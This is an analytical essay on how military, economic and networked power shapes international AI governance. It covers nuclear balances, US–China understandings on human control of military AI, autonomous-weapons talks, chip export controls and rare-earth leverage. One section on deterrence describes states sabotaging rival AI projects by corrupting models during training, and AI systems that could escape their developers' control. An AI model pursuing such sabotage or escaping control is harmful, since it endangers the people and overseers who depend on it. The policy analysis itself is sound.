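# How power across military, economic and transnational domains shapes international AI governance

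## The three arenas and what counts as leverage

International AI governance means making and maintaining rules for artificial intelligence that extend beyond a single state, through treaties, technical standards, shared principles and the organisations that oversee them. It is young, and Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call it a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no institution at the top. They cite a Council of Europe count of 166 regulatory initiatives launched by international organisations from 2015 to 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. They also describe two pressures that move rule-making to the international level. A state that regulates lightly may gain an edge in AI, which tempts its rivals to do the same. And the multinational firms that build AI operate in many jurisdictions,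 so no single regulator can reach everything they do.

Negotiations over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are a small and difficult part of international AI governance. The governments involved have very different means of getting their way. One may lead in arms while another controls a material essential to the first, and none of them fully controls companies, criminals or software that anyone can copy. How far these differences help or hinder an agreement depends on whether a state that is strong in one area can use that strength to get results in another, which is a question much older than AI.

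### Nye's three boards

The best-known image of this unevenness comes from *The Paradox of American Power*, by the political scientist Joseph Nye (2002). Nye, who had been an assistant secretary of defense and chaired the US National Intelligence Council, was arguing against commentators who thought the United States could act alone now that the Soviet Union was gone. He compared world politics to chess on three boards stacked one above another. Each board is an arena, a field in which states and others hold and use power.

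Nye saw only one player on the top board, the military arena. Only the United States could use force anywhere in the world, its military budget equalled those of the next eight countries combined, and he expected its lead to last well into the century. He saw several players on the middle board, the economic arena, where the United States, Europe, Japan and China accounted for more than two-thirds of the world economy. The United States could not start a trade round without the others, and the Europeans vetoed General Electric's merger with Honeywell after the US Justice Department had approved it. The bottom board, the transnational arena, consists of activity across borders that governments do not fully control. Nye's examples ranged from bankers moving money by computer to terrorist networks, and he saw no order in how power was distributed among them. Governments could deal with the problems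 in this arena only by working together.

Nye warned that a player who watches only one of the three boards will lose. His main example was al-Qaeda, which by press reports of the time had cells in sixty countries. He reckoned that armed force was about a quarter of the answer. Bombing Hamburg or Kuala Lumpur was not an option, so the rest of the work fell to police, customs officers, immigration officials and people who trace money, all of whom need help from colleagues abroad. He thought American spending on missile defence was similarly narrow, since an attacker could more easily hide a weapon of mass destruction in the hold of a ship.

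Some details of this picture have aged better than others. The military board has changed least, at least in terms of global reach. In *The Future of Power*, Nye (2011) expected China to need several decades before it could project force worldwide. But a state can contest the waters near its own coast without matching the United States everywhere, and in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition*, Nye (2023) wrote of competing with China's navy over freedom of navigation in the South China Sea.

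Nye's forecast of when China's economy would catch up with America's was wrong, or at least too early. In 2002 he projected that China's total output would equal America's by about 2025. In 2011 he thought China would probably pass the United States some time in the 2020s, and by December 2022 he said only that it might or might not do so by the 2030s, at market exchange rates. The answer depends heavily on the measure, since China moved ahead in the 2010s by purchasing power. Taking questions on the 2002 book, Nye had joked that social scientists should never put a prediction and a date in the same sentence. Japan's place among four economic centres also looks dated, while China, as Nye noted in 2022, has become the largest trading partner of more countries than the United States is.

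A bigger gap in the 2002 description, at least for AI, is that it measures economic power mostly by size. Size is a poor guide to which states can block others, because even a fairly small economy can hold a chokepoint, which is a supply or service that others need and cannot soon replace, and that one or a few states can cut off. The most important chokepoints for AI are advanced chips, the machines that make them, and rare-earth minerals. Governments use these chokepoints through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it.

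Nye's account of the transnational domain also needs revising for AI. He attributed the domain's growth to the falling cost of computing, which dropped a thousandfold between 1970 and 2000 and let in people who had been priced out. He expected power to spread from governments to everyone else, and he thought this harder to understand than the rise of a new great power because it has so little historical precedent. AI spreads power to many people but also concentrates it in a few large developers. Only a few firms and states can afford to train a frontier model, and Tallberg and colleagues find that development is concentrated in a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe. But copying a model costs almost nothing once its developer has released it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

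### What a state has and what it can get

All these descriptions measure power by counting resources such as budgets, output and firms. In a 1990 essay reprinted in his 2023 collection, Nye observed that politicians commonly define power this way, by population, territory, economic size and armed forces, because people associate the ability to control others with owning such resources. He argued that the proof of power is whether other states change their behaviour. He also distinguished power over other countries from power over outcomes. A government might press ten partners into adopting its AI safety tests, but a laboratory in an eleventh country could still create the danger it feared.

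Leverage is defined by results. It is the ability to change another party's choice by changing what that party gains from agreeing or loses from refusing. This is narrower than Nye's 2011 definition of power, which includes threats, payments, and attraction and persuasion. Leverage covers only threats and payments. Attraction works on what the other side wants, and deciding which questions get discussed is another kind of influence that counting threats and payments will miss.

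Whether a resource gives a state power depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. The political scientist David Baldwin made this argument in *Power Analysis and World Politics* in 1979, a few years after the United States had lost in Vietnam and Arab oil producers had defied it with an embargo. He called the frequent failure of well-armed and rich states to get results the paradox of unrealised power. The common explanation was that these states lacked the skill or will to use their resources well. Baldwin instead faulted the forecast that they would succeed. The strong state, he wrote, "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources were suited to a different task.

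The analysis of frontier AI therefore has to begin with what governments would ask of one another. Four requests are likely, and they differ greatly in how much a government would give up by agreeing.

- Testing. Developers, or public institutes, would check a model for dangerous abilities before release, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or help with biological weapons, and states would share methods or results.
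- Incident reports. Governments would warn one another when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm across a border. An agreed line for such warnings is an incident channel.
- Limits. States would forbid certain uses, cap the computing power that goes into a training run, or hold back a release until safeguards are ready.
- Inspection. Outsiders would examine data centres, records or models to see whether a party keeps its word. This is one form of verification, the general term for the means by which one party checks on another.

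Sending a warning about an incident causes the sender some embarrassment. An inspection may expose trade and military secrets, and a limit may force a government to give up the lead it thinks it has. Leverage that is enough to secure a warning can therefore be far too weak to secure an inspection. In every case, companies must also be persuaded, because they do most of the complying with what governments sign.

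### Dependence as a source of leverage

Much leverage comes from what each side would lose if dealings stopped. Nye and Robert Keohane, another American political scientist, developed the vocabulary for this in their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*.

Sensitivity is how quickly and severely a change abroad hurts a country before it has altered its policies. Two countries that each import a third of their oil are equally sensitive to a jump in the price. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after a country has had time to adjust. If one of the two can turn to its own wells at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is more vulnerable. Asymmetric interdependence is mutual dependence in which one side would lose more than the other if the relationship broke down. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so it would lose more than the United States if trade between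 them stopped.

In the study of bargaining, a party's no-agreement payoff is what it gets if the talks fail. The better that payoff, the less the party must concede. A state that can already test every model sold on its territory loses little if talks on joint testing collapse, so it can wait for good terms.

Vulnerability lowers a party's no-agreement payoff, so asymmetric interdependence gives the less dependent party leverage. Sensitivity is a weaker basis for a threat because it fades as the target finds substitutes. In 2002, Nye used this reasoning to dismiss the prospect of a Chinese and Russian front against the United States, since each needed more from Washington than it could get from the other. That inference was sound at the time but no longer holds. Leverage shifts with dependence, and Russia has relied heavily on Beijing since it broke with the West after invading Ukraine in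 2022.

### Two predictions about who decides

Keohane and Nye also described complex interdependence, an ideal type at the opposite extreme from the traditional view that states compete for security above all else. It has three features. Societies deal with one another through many channels, including companies, scientists and lower-ranking officials as well as foreign ministries. Issues have no fixed order of importance, so security does not automatically come first. Governments do not use military force against one another over the issues in question. The relationship between the United States and Canada comes close to this type, but Keohane and Nye thought that most relationships lie somewhere between the two extremes.

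The United States and China are a mixed case. Nye pointed out that they trade heavily, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and that American and allied universities admitted several hundred thousand Chinese students before the pandemic. Yet each prepares its forces for war with the other, and both tend to put security first when a technology has military uses.

These two worlds imply different answers about who will decide the outcome of a negotiation, so it matters which one the negotiation resembles. Keohane and Nye set out the answers as rival models.

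In the overall-structure model, the states that are strongest in general, above all in military terms, shape the rules on every issue. If a weaker state does unusually well on one issue, the strong state links that issue to others where it has the advantage, until the results match the general ranking. In the issue-structure model, each issue, such as fisheries or currencies, has its own ranking, and the states with the resources that matter for that issue decide its rules. Strong states try to link issues but mostly fail, because power on one issue is hard to use on another. When Keohane and Nye compared such models with the history of money and of the oceans, they concluded that no single model was enough.

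The predictions for AI differ widely in Russia's case. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but no AI company near the frontier. It should have a large say in rules for frontier AI if overall structure decides, but very little if issue structure does. In the second case, the Netherlands, home of the firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, should count for more. Nye described Russia as a declining power with enormous resources that it can employ as a spoiler, and wrecking an agreement often takes fewer resources than writing one. A state with little power to shape a rule may therefore still be one whose consent, or at least indifference, the others need.

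### Does strength carry over?

The two models rest on different assumptions about fungibility, which is how far power in one arena can be used to get results in another. Money is highly fungible, and the dispute is over whether anything in politics is similarly fungible. Military force is the main example.

Baldwin thought that nothing in politics works as money does in a market. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. A state that can deter nuclear attack has no market where it can trade that ability for, for example, leadership of the developing world, and no common unit for measuring what each is worth. His best argument is that what helps a state in one setting can hurt it in another. Nuclear weapons, he wrote, make it harder for an American to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. Weapons built for a first strike may weaken deterrence, because they give the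 other side reason to fear waiting. If an asset can become a liability in this way, adding up a state's assets to find its general strength makes no sense.

He allowed that some resources are more fungible than others, and that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises would rank high in most settings. He treated low fungibility as a working assumption, which he thought best suited to correcting the errors of his day. Scholars then often exaggerated how far power carries over from one area to another, and he could find hardly any who understated it.

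Robert Art, also an American political scientist, took the other side in a 1996 article, *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force*. He argued that force seldom has to be converted in the way Baldwin imagined, because it shapes the conditions under which every other bargain takes place. American protection after 1945 let the countries of Western Europe open their markets to one another, and to a recovering West Germany, with less fear that a neighbour would turn new wealth into new armies. Military power therefore affected economic results even though no one traded troops for tariff cuts. A protector can also explicitly tie its protection to something else it wants. In 1967, during talks over the cost of American troops in West Germany, the German central bank promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for American gold.

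This argument is right that security comes before most other goods. Nye, who did not think force could solve every problem, compared security to oxygen, which people notice only when it runs short. Others will listen to whoever provides security on other matters too.

In Art's examples, though, the states that gave way were all allies under American protection. This kind of spillover occurs because one state relies on another for its safety, which a rival does not do. Washington may well be able to draw on its alliances when it asks Tokyo or Seoul for a common position on testing AI models. When it asks Beijing, American military power is at best irrelevant and quite possibly harmful, since a government that fears attack has more reason to hide what its systems can do and to refuse inspectors. On this reading, Baldwin is the better guide to how rivals bargain over AI safety, and Art to how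 each rival gathers its allies beforehand. Wealth may give leverage even over a rival, which may want a market or a supply when it does not want protection. Both Art and Baldwin considered wealth more fungible than force.

### Two choices that look like one

A government decides separately how many arenas to draw its leverage from and how many issues to put into one agreement, though discussions of this subject often conflate the two decisions. In a single-issue strategy, a government tries to settle one issue alone, using only leverage from that issue's arena. In issue linkage, it makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement or conduct on another. Other combinations are possible, as the four invented examples below show.

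| | One issue in the agreement | Several issues in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage from one arena | Two governments exchange warnings about AI incidents that spread across borders. Each has only its own warnings to offer or withhold. | A state with a large market lets foreign AI firms sell there, in return for one package of safety tests, incident reports and privacy rules. |
| Leverage from several arenas | A government asks only for inspection of large data centres. Its partner relies on it for cloud computing and for military protection, and neither is up for negotiation. | Two rivals settle limits on AI training, sales of chips and the role of AI in nuclear command, and each part takes effect only if the others do. |

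The request for inspections is the least stable of these arrangements. The partner will think about its cloud services and its protection even if nobody mentions them, and that may be enough to secure its agreement. But once the stronger government says it will end the cloud contracts unless inspectors are admitted, it has linked the issues, whatever the treaty is called. The number of issues in a bargain depends on what each side has made conditional on what. Linking them may or may not leave both sides better off than separate deals would, depending on what each gains and loses.

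The breadth of an agreement doesn't show whether linkage took place. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish horizontal rules, which cover several policy areas, from vertical ones, which cover a single area or application. The AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, are horizontal. A protocol on autonomous weapons, long under discussion within a United Nations convention on conventional arms, would be vertical. Governments could accept the OECD's non-binding principles without giving up anything on trade or arms, while a narrow weapons protocol might pass only because one state had promised another something unrelated.

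## Military power: threats, deterrence and human control of weapons

A government can use its armed forces to influence talks about AI safety either by threatening to attack what the other side is building or by offering to hold back some of its own weapons if the other side does the same. A threat might stop a dangerous training run. It would be much less useful for getting honest test results or early warning of an accident, because the threatened government knows best what its laboratories have found and can withhold it. Fear of attack also gives a government a reason to refuse inspectors, though it may instead lead the government to admit them to avoid being attacked.

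### The military balance in 2026

China has around 620 nuclear warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which presents the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States and Russia each stockpile roughly 3,700 to 4,400 warheads and deploy more than 1,700 of them, according to SIPRI figures reported by The News, a Pakistani newspaper. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into silo fields in its north, and by about 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. It would still have far fewer warheads, since even 1,000 would be about a quarter of what either country has today. No treaty has capped any of these arsenals since New START, the last agreement to limit American and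 Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

The United States' advantage of about six to one over China probably gives it little leverage in a negotiation over AI, because China's smaller force is already large enough to make a war ruinous for both countries.

Cyber forces are harder to compare, because governments hide them and nobody can count them like warheads. Known uses include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, both listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Frontier AI now adds directly to cyber power. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who ran US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, calls current models the most powerful hacking weapons anyone has created and puts China eight months behind the United States in AI. If he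 is right about the models, both governments will treat a limit on frontier AI as a limit on a weapon.

The United States and China are also bringing AI into their conventional forces. On 30 September 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Epoch Times). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. AI already helps pick targets in war. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, reports that tens of thousands of Israeli and American strikes in Gaza and Iran relied on such systems.

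### Deterring a project by threatening to wreck it

The most ambitious claim for military power in this field is that it could stop a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through such a system, and that each state would hold back because it expected this. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument, which has four steps, and answered its critics.

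A rival must detect the project. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that a developer cannot easily hide them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, so a capable intelligence service can learn what goes on inside.

The rival must then judge the project dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja single out intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. A state that managed this first might pull so far ahead that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protected them. Or it might lose control of the systems it had built, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Both possibilities give other states grounds for alarm, and a promise of peaceful use would not reassure them.

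Next, the rival threatens to interfere. The threats escalate from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Finally, the leader has to believe the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think it will, because the rival sees its own survival at stake and the leader can't protect its project without slowing it down. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose here, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a saboteur acts before the danger arrives. The saboteur therefore doesn't need forces that could survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

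If all four steps hold, a state that trails badly in AI has a veto over how the race ends, because sabotaging a training run is much easier than matching it. One capable rival is enough, so Russia would regain influence despite having no company near the frontier. The threat of sabotage makes failed talks worse for the leader, which could otherwise carry on without an agreement but now may lose its project. The leader therefore has a reason to show its rivals that its data centres are doing nothing they need to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to inspections and verified limits in this way.

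However, a veto can only block, so China could not use it to obtain an American model or a share in an American discovery. The United States would also hold the same veto over China.

### Where the threat could fail

Detection is the weakest step in deterrence by sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic to whom Hendrycks and Khoja respond, points out that states see little of each other's AI work and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on each side being able to see the other's projects and sabotage them. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not which model is training inside it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better surveillance may eventually make covert sabotage infeasible. If frontier projects could also withstand cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes,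 the most dangerous option.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protection on this scale would take time and effort that a developer in a race can hardly spare. They also urge states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. That request is hard to follow because the measures that keep a foreign intelligence service out of a laboratory are largely the ones that keep thieves from stealing its models, and a government worried about criminals and terrorists will want them.

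Critics also say that nobody has defined what would trigger an attack. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work even if the threshold is somewhat vague. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that no one has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weaker than they suppose, because everyone would notice if the grid went down. AI moves gradually from assisting research to conducting it, and this happens inside a company, so two intelligence services could honestly disagree about whether the change has taken place.

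Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to hold back. A state that halts its project loses about as much as it would in a successful attack, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 1,000 to a state and trying costs 100. If sabotage stops four attempts in five, an attempt still brings in 100 on average (a fifth of 1,000, less the cost). Holding back becomes the better choice only if sabotage succeeds more than nine times in ten or does harm well beyond the project. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on if it expected a firm response. They add that the threat would still slow down a state that did, push it toward less risky methods and expose its intentions. Those are real benefits, though they amount to delay more than deterrence.

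Rehman and colleagues fear that an attack launched too early, on poor intelligence, would lead to escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from building superintelligence at all, and that an agreed ladder of responses would reduce it. They are right that states would be tempted to sabotage one another even if no one had written a theory of it. But they compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which escalated to war. The yearbook summary by SIPRI (2026) lists Iran against Israel and the United States among the six interstate armed conflicts of 2025, and Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China do, so a threat to launch missiles at their data centres is hard to believe.

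Given these objections, MAIM seems more convincing as a warning than as a policy. A state that leads in AI cannot assume that well-armed rivals will let it win. How much they could force it to concede depends on whether they can see what it is doing and act against it without going to war.

### What Lima and Shenzhen settled

The understandings the United States and China have reached on military AI are far more modest. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) stress in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this was not a formal agreement.

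Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations are from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

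These versions differ widely in scope. Read literally, the broadest would apply when a drone picks out a truck. The narrowest would let software choose every target once a person had ordered the operation. Involvement is also a weaker standard than control, since an officer who clicks to approve a list of targets is involved but may not control how they are chosen.

China's account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. VOA reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it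 will work. Some further support for Bessent's version also comes from the American side. American delegates at arms talks in Geneva that week said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons.

Neither understanding includes a way to verify compliance, and it is hard to see what method would work. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or software makes a decision, and no nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command system to find out.

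### Why these could be settled alone

MacCarthy and Schonander explain the promise made in Lima by arguing that each government had its own reasons to keep AI away from the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They only had to negotiate when and where to say so. According to The News, analysts believe that AI in nuclear command is used only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring, so neither side had to remove anything to keep the promise. Neither had to give up a lead in AI either, because a country can leave the final decision to a person however advanced its AI is.

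McGuire, who is sceptical of almost any AI agreement with Beijing, calls the Lima statement sensible and important. He also thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", the only military capability for which the US and China would willingly do without AI.

The Shenzhen understanding looks like a counterexample, since it covers more than nuclear weapons. Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", and the timing partly supports him. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the meeting, and the leaders still reached their understanding. The two governments also discussed trade and nuclear weapons at the meeting, but nothing public suggests that either made human control conditional on those issues.

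It is harder to judge whether the restraint required giving up much, because that depends on what the words mean. Earlier that autumn, during about fifteen hours of editing in Geneva, American and Russian delegates removed from a draft UN text the requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Such a check is close to what Bessent's broadest sentence would require. So Washington resisted the commitment when it was specific and could slow down a strike, and accepted it two months later in a form that left its terms undefined. Liao worries about this lack of definition. He told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

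McGuire's claim therefore still holds after Shenzhen, though that depends on how "major" is defined. Leverage played no visible part in either understanding. Rivals can evidently settle one issue while they dispute others, provided both already want the same thing and neither has to give anything up. Inspections of data centres and caps on training don't meet those conditions.

### Arms control as a contest

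Chinese strategic thinking makes the harder requests even more difficult to agree on. McGuire reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Someone who thinks this way will ask which country's lead a proposed limit would preserve.

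Another reason, McGuire argues, is that China's leaders have been through nothing like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until that crisis frightened them, and within nine months they had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

He is an American who favours a hard line, and PLA strategists do not speak for the whole Chinese government. But readers can follow the logic without sharing his distrust. If a state with 620 warheads agrees to a ceiling on arsenals, it must either accept permanent inferiority or persuade two much larger powers to come down to its level. A cap on frontier AI would look much the same to a government that is eight months behind and expects to catch up.

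McGuire concludes that the United States should widen its lead over China. If tighter chip controls stretched that lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, he argues, Beijing would welcome even modest limits on American systems and would be too afraid of detection to cheat. His own evidence on arms control points the other way. China has been far behind in warheads for decades, and by his account it has refused substantive limits throughout. SIPRI's figures show that it is responding to the gap by building more. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A much larger American lead could persuade China to negotiate, as McGuire hopes, but it could also make sabotage more attractive to China.

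### Autonomous weapons and the multilateral talks

Other governments have tried to write rules for military AI that would bind everyone, mainly through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention can act only if all 128 parties agree. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a committee of the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that a group of fifty led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

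The convention's review conference met in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and ended with much less. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Government experts have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw it as another delay after about fourteen years of discussion.

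The United States was less obstructive than Russia but wanted a similar result. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates looked for a consensus text while the Russians stalled. Washington prefers to let each state impose its own controls under the existing laws of war, and it had proposed spending five years agreeing on a mandate. Britain did not join the Irish-led call. France and Germany were reportedly among the fifty states in October, but among those that wanted a non-binding accord in November.

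China, by contrast, voiced support for, or at least openness to, a new protocol. This is evidence against the view that Beijing treats all arms control as a trap, though it may have risked little by taking this position while Russia was certain to object.

Russia's veto came from the consensus rule, not its armed strength, and Panama could have used the same rule. Military power matters more when other states consider bypassing Russia. States that gave up on consensus over cluster munitions wrote a separate treaty in 2008, and they could do the same for autonomous weapons. But the states most likely to stay out of such a treaty are those whose weapons it would most need to cover.

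The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain in 2023. The summits avoid the veto by asking only for voluntary endorsements. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. China declined to endorse the more detailed document that about sixty countries supported in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

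## Economic power: chips, minerals and access to models

The United States and China are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres, but each already restricts what the other can buy to build and equip them. Economic pressure costs less than force and is easier to withdraw, so it seems a more promising way to get a rival to accept tests or limits on its AI. But it weakens over time, because a country that loses a supplier starts looking for another.

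### Networks that let a state watch or block

Keohane and Nye's idea of asymmetric interdependence is mostly about pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks that many countries share, such as those that carry payments and data. Businesses tend to join the network most others already use, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. In finance the imbalance grew, although Keohane and Nye had expected rival hubs to appear and the imbalance to shrink. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

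A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect the information that passes through the hub. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could observe everyone else. Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, described American surveillance of the internet as "a home game for us".

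To use a hub against other countries, a state needs the hub on its territory, a law that lets it give orders to the firms running the hub, and an agency that can enforce those orders. In finance the United States has both the law and the agency, and its Treasury can punish foreign banks that deal with a country under sanctions. The European Union had SWIFT on its soil but no comparable agency, so it could use SWIFT against another country only when all its members agreed. As of 2019, the United States could use the internet to watch other countries but not to cut them off, because it had no legal means of making its internet companies do so.

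The most important network of this kind for AI is the supply chain for advanced chips. American firms design most of these chips, but the factories are largely in Taiwan and depend on Dutch and Japanese machines. Washington therefore needs either to secure those governments' cooperation or to override them. It overrides them with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

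### When a cut-off forces a concession

Whether a cut-off works depends heavily on time. Let *c* be what it costs the target each year, *T* the number of years until the target has a substitute, and *K* the cost of giving the sender what it wants. The target does better to concede if

*c* × *T* > *K*

Suppose a country would lose 10 a year from a cut-off and 20 from making the concession. If a substitute is three years away, the country would lose 30 by holding out, so it yields. If the substitute is only one year away, it would lose 10, so it refuses. The break-even point is two years. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the yearly loss stays constant and then drops to zero. In practice, a substitute usually arrives gradually.

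The sender loses too. Suppose it values the concession at 25 and gives up 4 a year in sales. Three years of pressure would cost it 12, which is worthwhile if the pressure eventually works. But if the target retaliates with a cut-off that costs the sender another 6 a year, the three-year cost rises to 30, more than the concession is worth. The sender may even be the one to give way if its own substitute is further off than the target's, since the same condition now applies to it.

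The target must also believe that conceding will bring lasting relief. If it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the supply will stay open, its expected saving falls from 30 to 18, which is less than it would lose by conceding. It will then refuse and keep working on its substitute.

Finally, the sender has to be willing to lift the restriction. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis of US chip policy, distinguishes foundational controls, meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries, from transactional ones, meant for bargaining. A government that restricts chips to limit its rival's supply undermines that goal by lifting the restriction, so it will demand large concessions or refuse to lift it at all. The target may meanwhile conclude that no concession would be enough.

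### Chip controls from 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment restrictions a year later. BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

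Each later round closed gaps in the one before. The first rule judged chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, slowed those connections and kept selling. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop goods from reaching China through intermediaries. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip too weak to train large models but with enough memory to run them well. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to the controls. By then, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, BIS aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

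China made no concessions in these years, on AI safety or any other subject, and Washington did not offer to lift the controls in exchange for any. The United States capped how advanced a chip China could buy and tried to get as far ahead as possible, an approach Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place." Among American allies, Japan and the Netherlands did make concessions by imposing their own restrictions on chip-making equipment. The American rules of 2023 were partly an attempt to match those restrictions.

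### Rare earths and the bargaining of 2025

In 2025 China discovered how much leverage its rare earths gave it. In early April, as China and the United States raised tariffs on each other, China began requiring export licenses for seven more rare earths. On 9 April the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China, and in May it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. China then held back licenses for rare earths and the magnets made from them, which threatened production lines around the world.

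In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025) reports that Washington had lifted the restriction by 3 July, apparently as part of a deal reached in talks in Geneva and London. China also made concessions on magnets.

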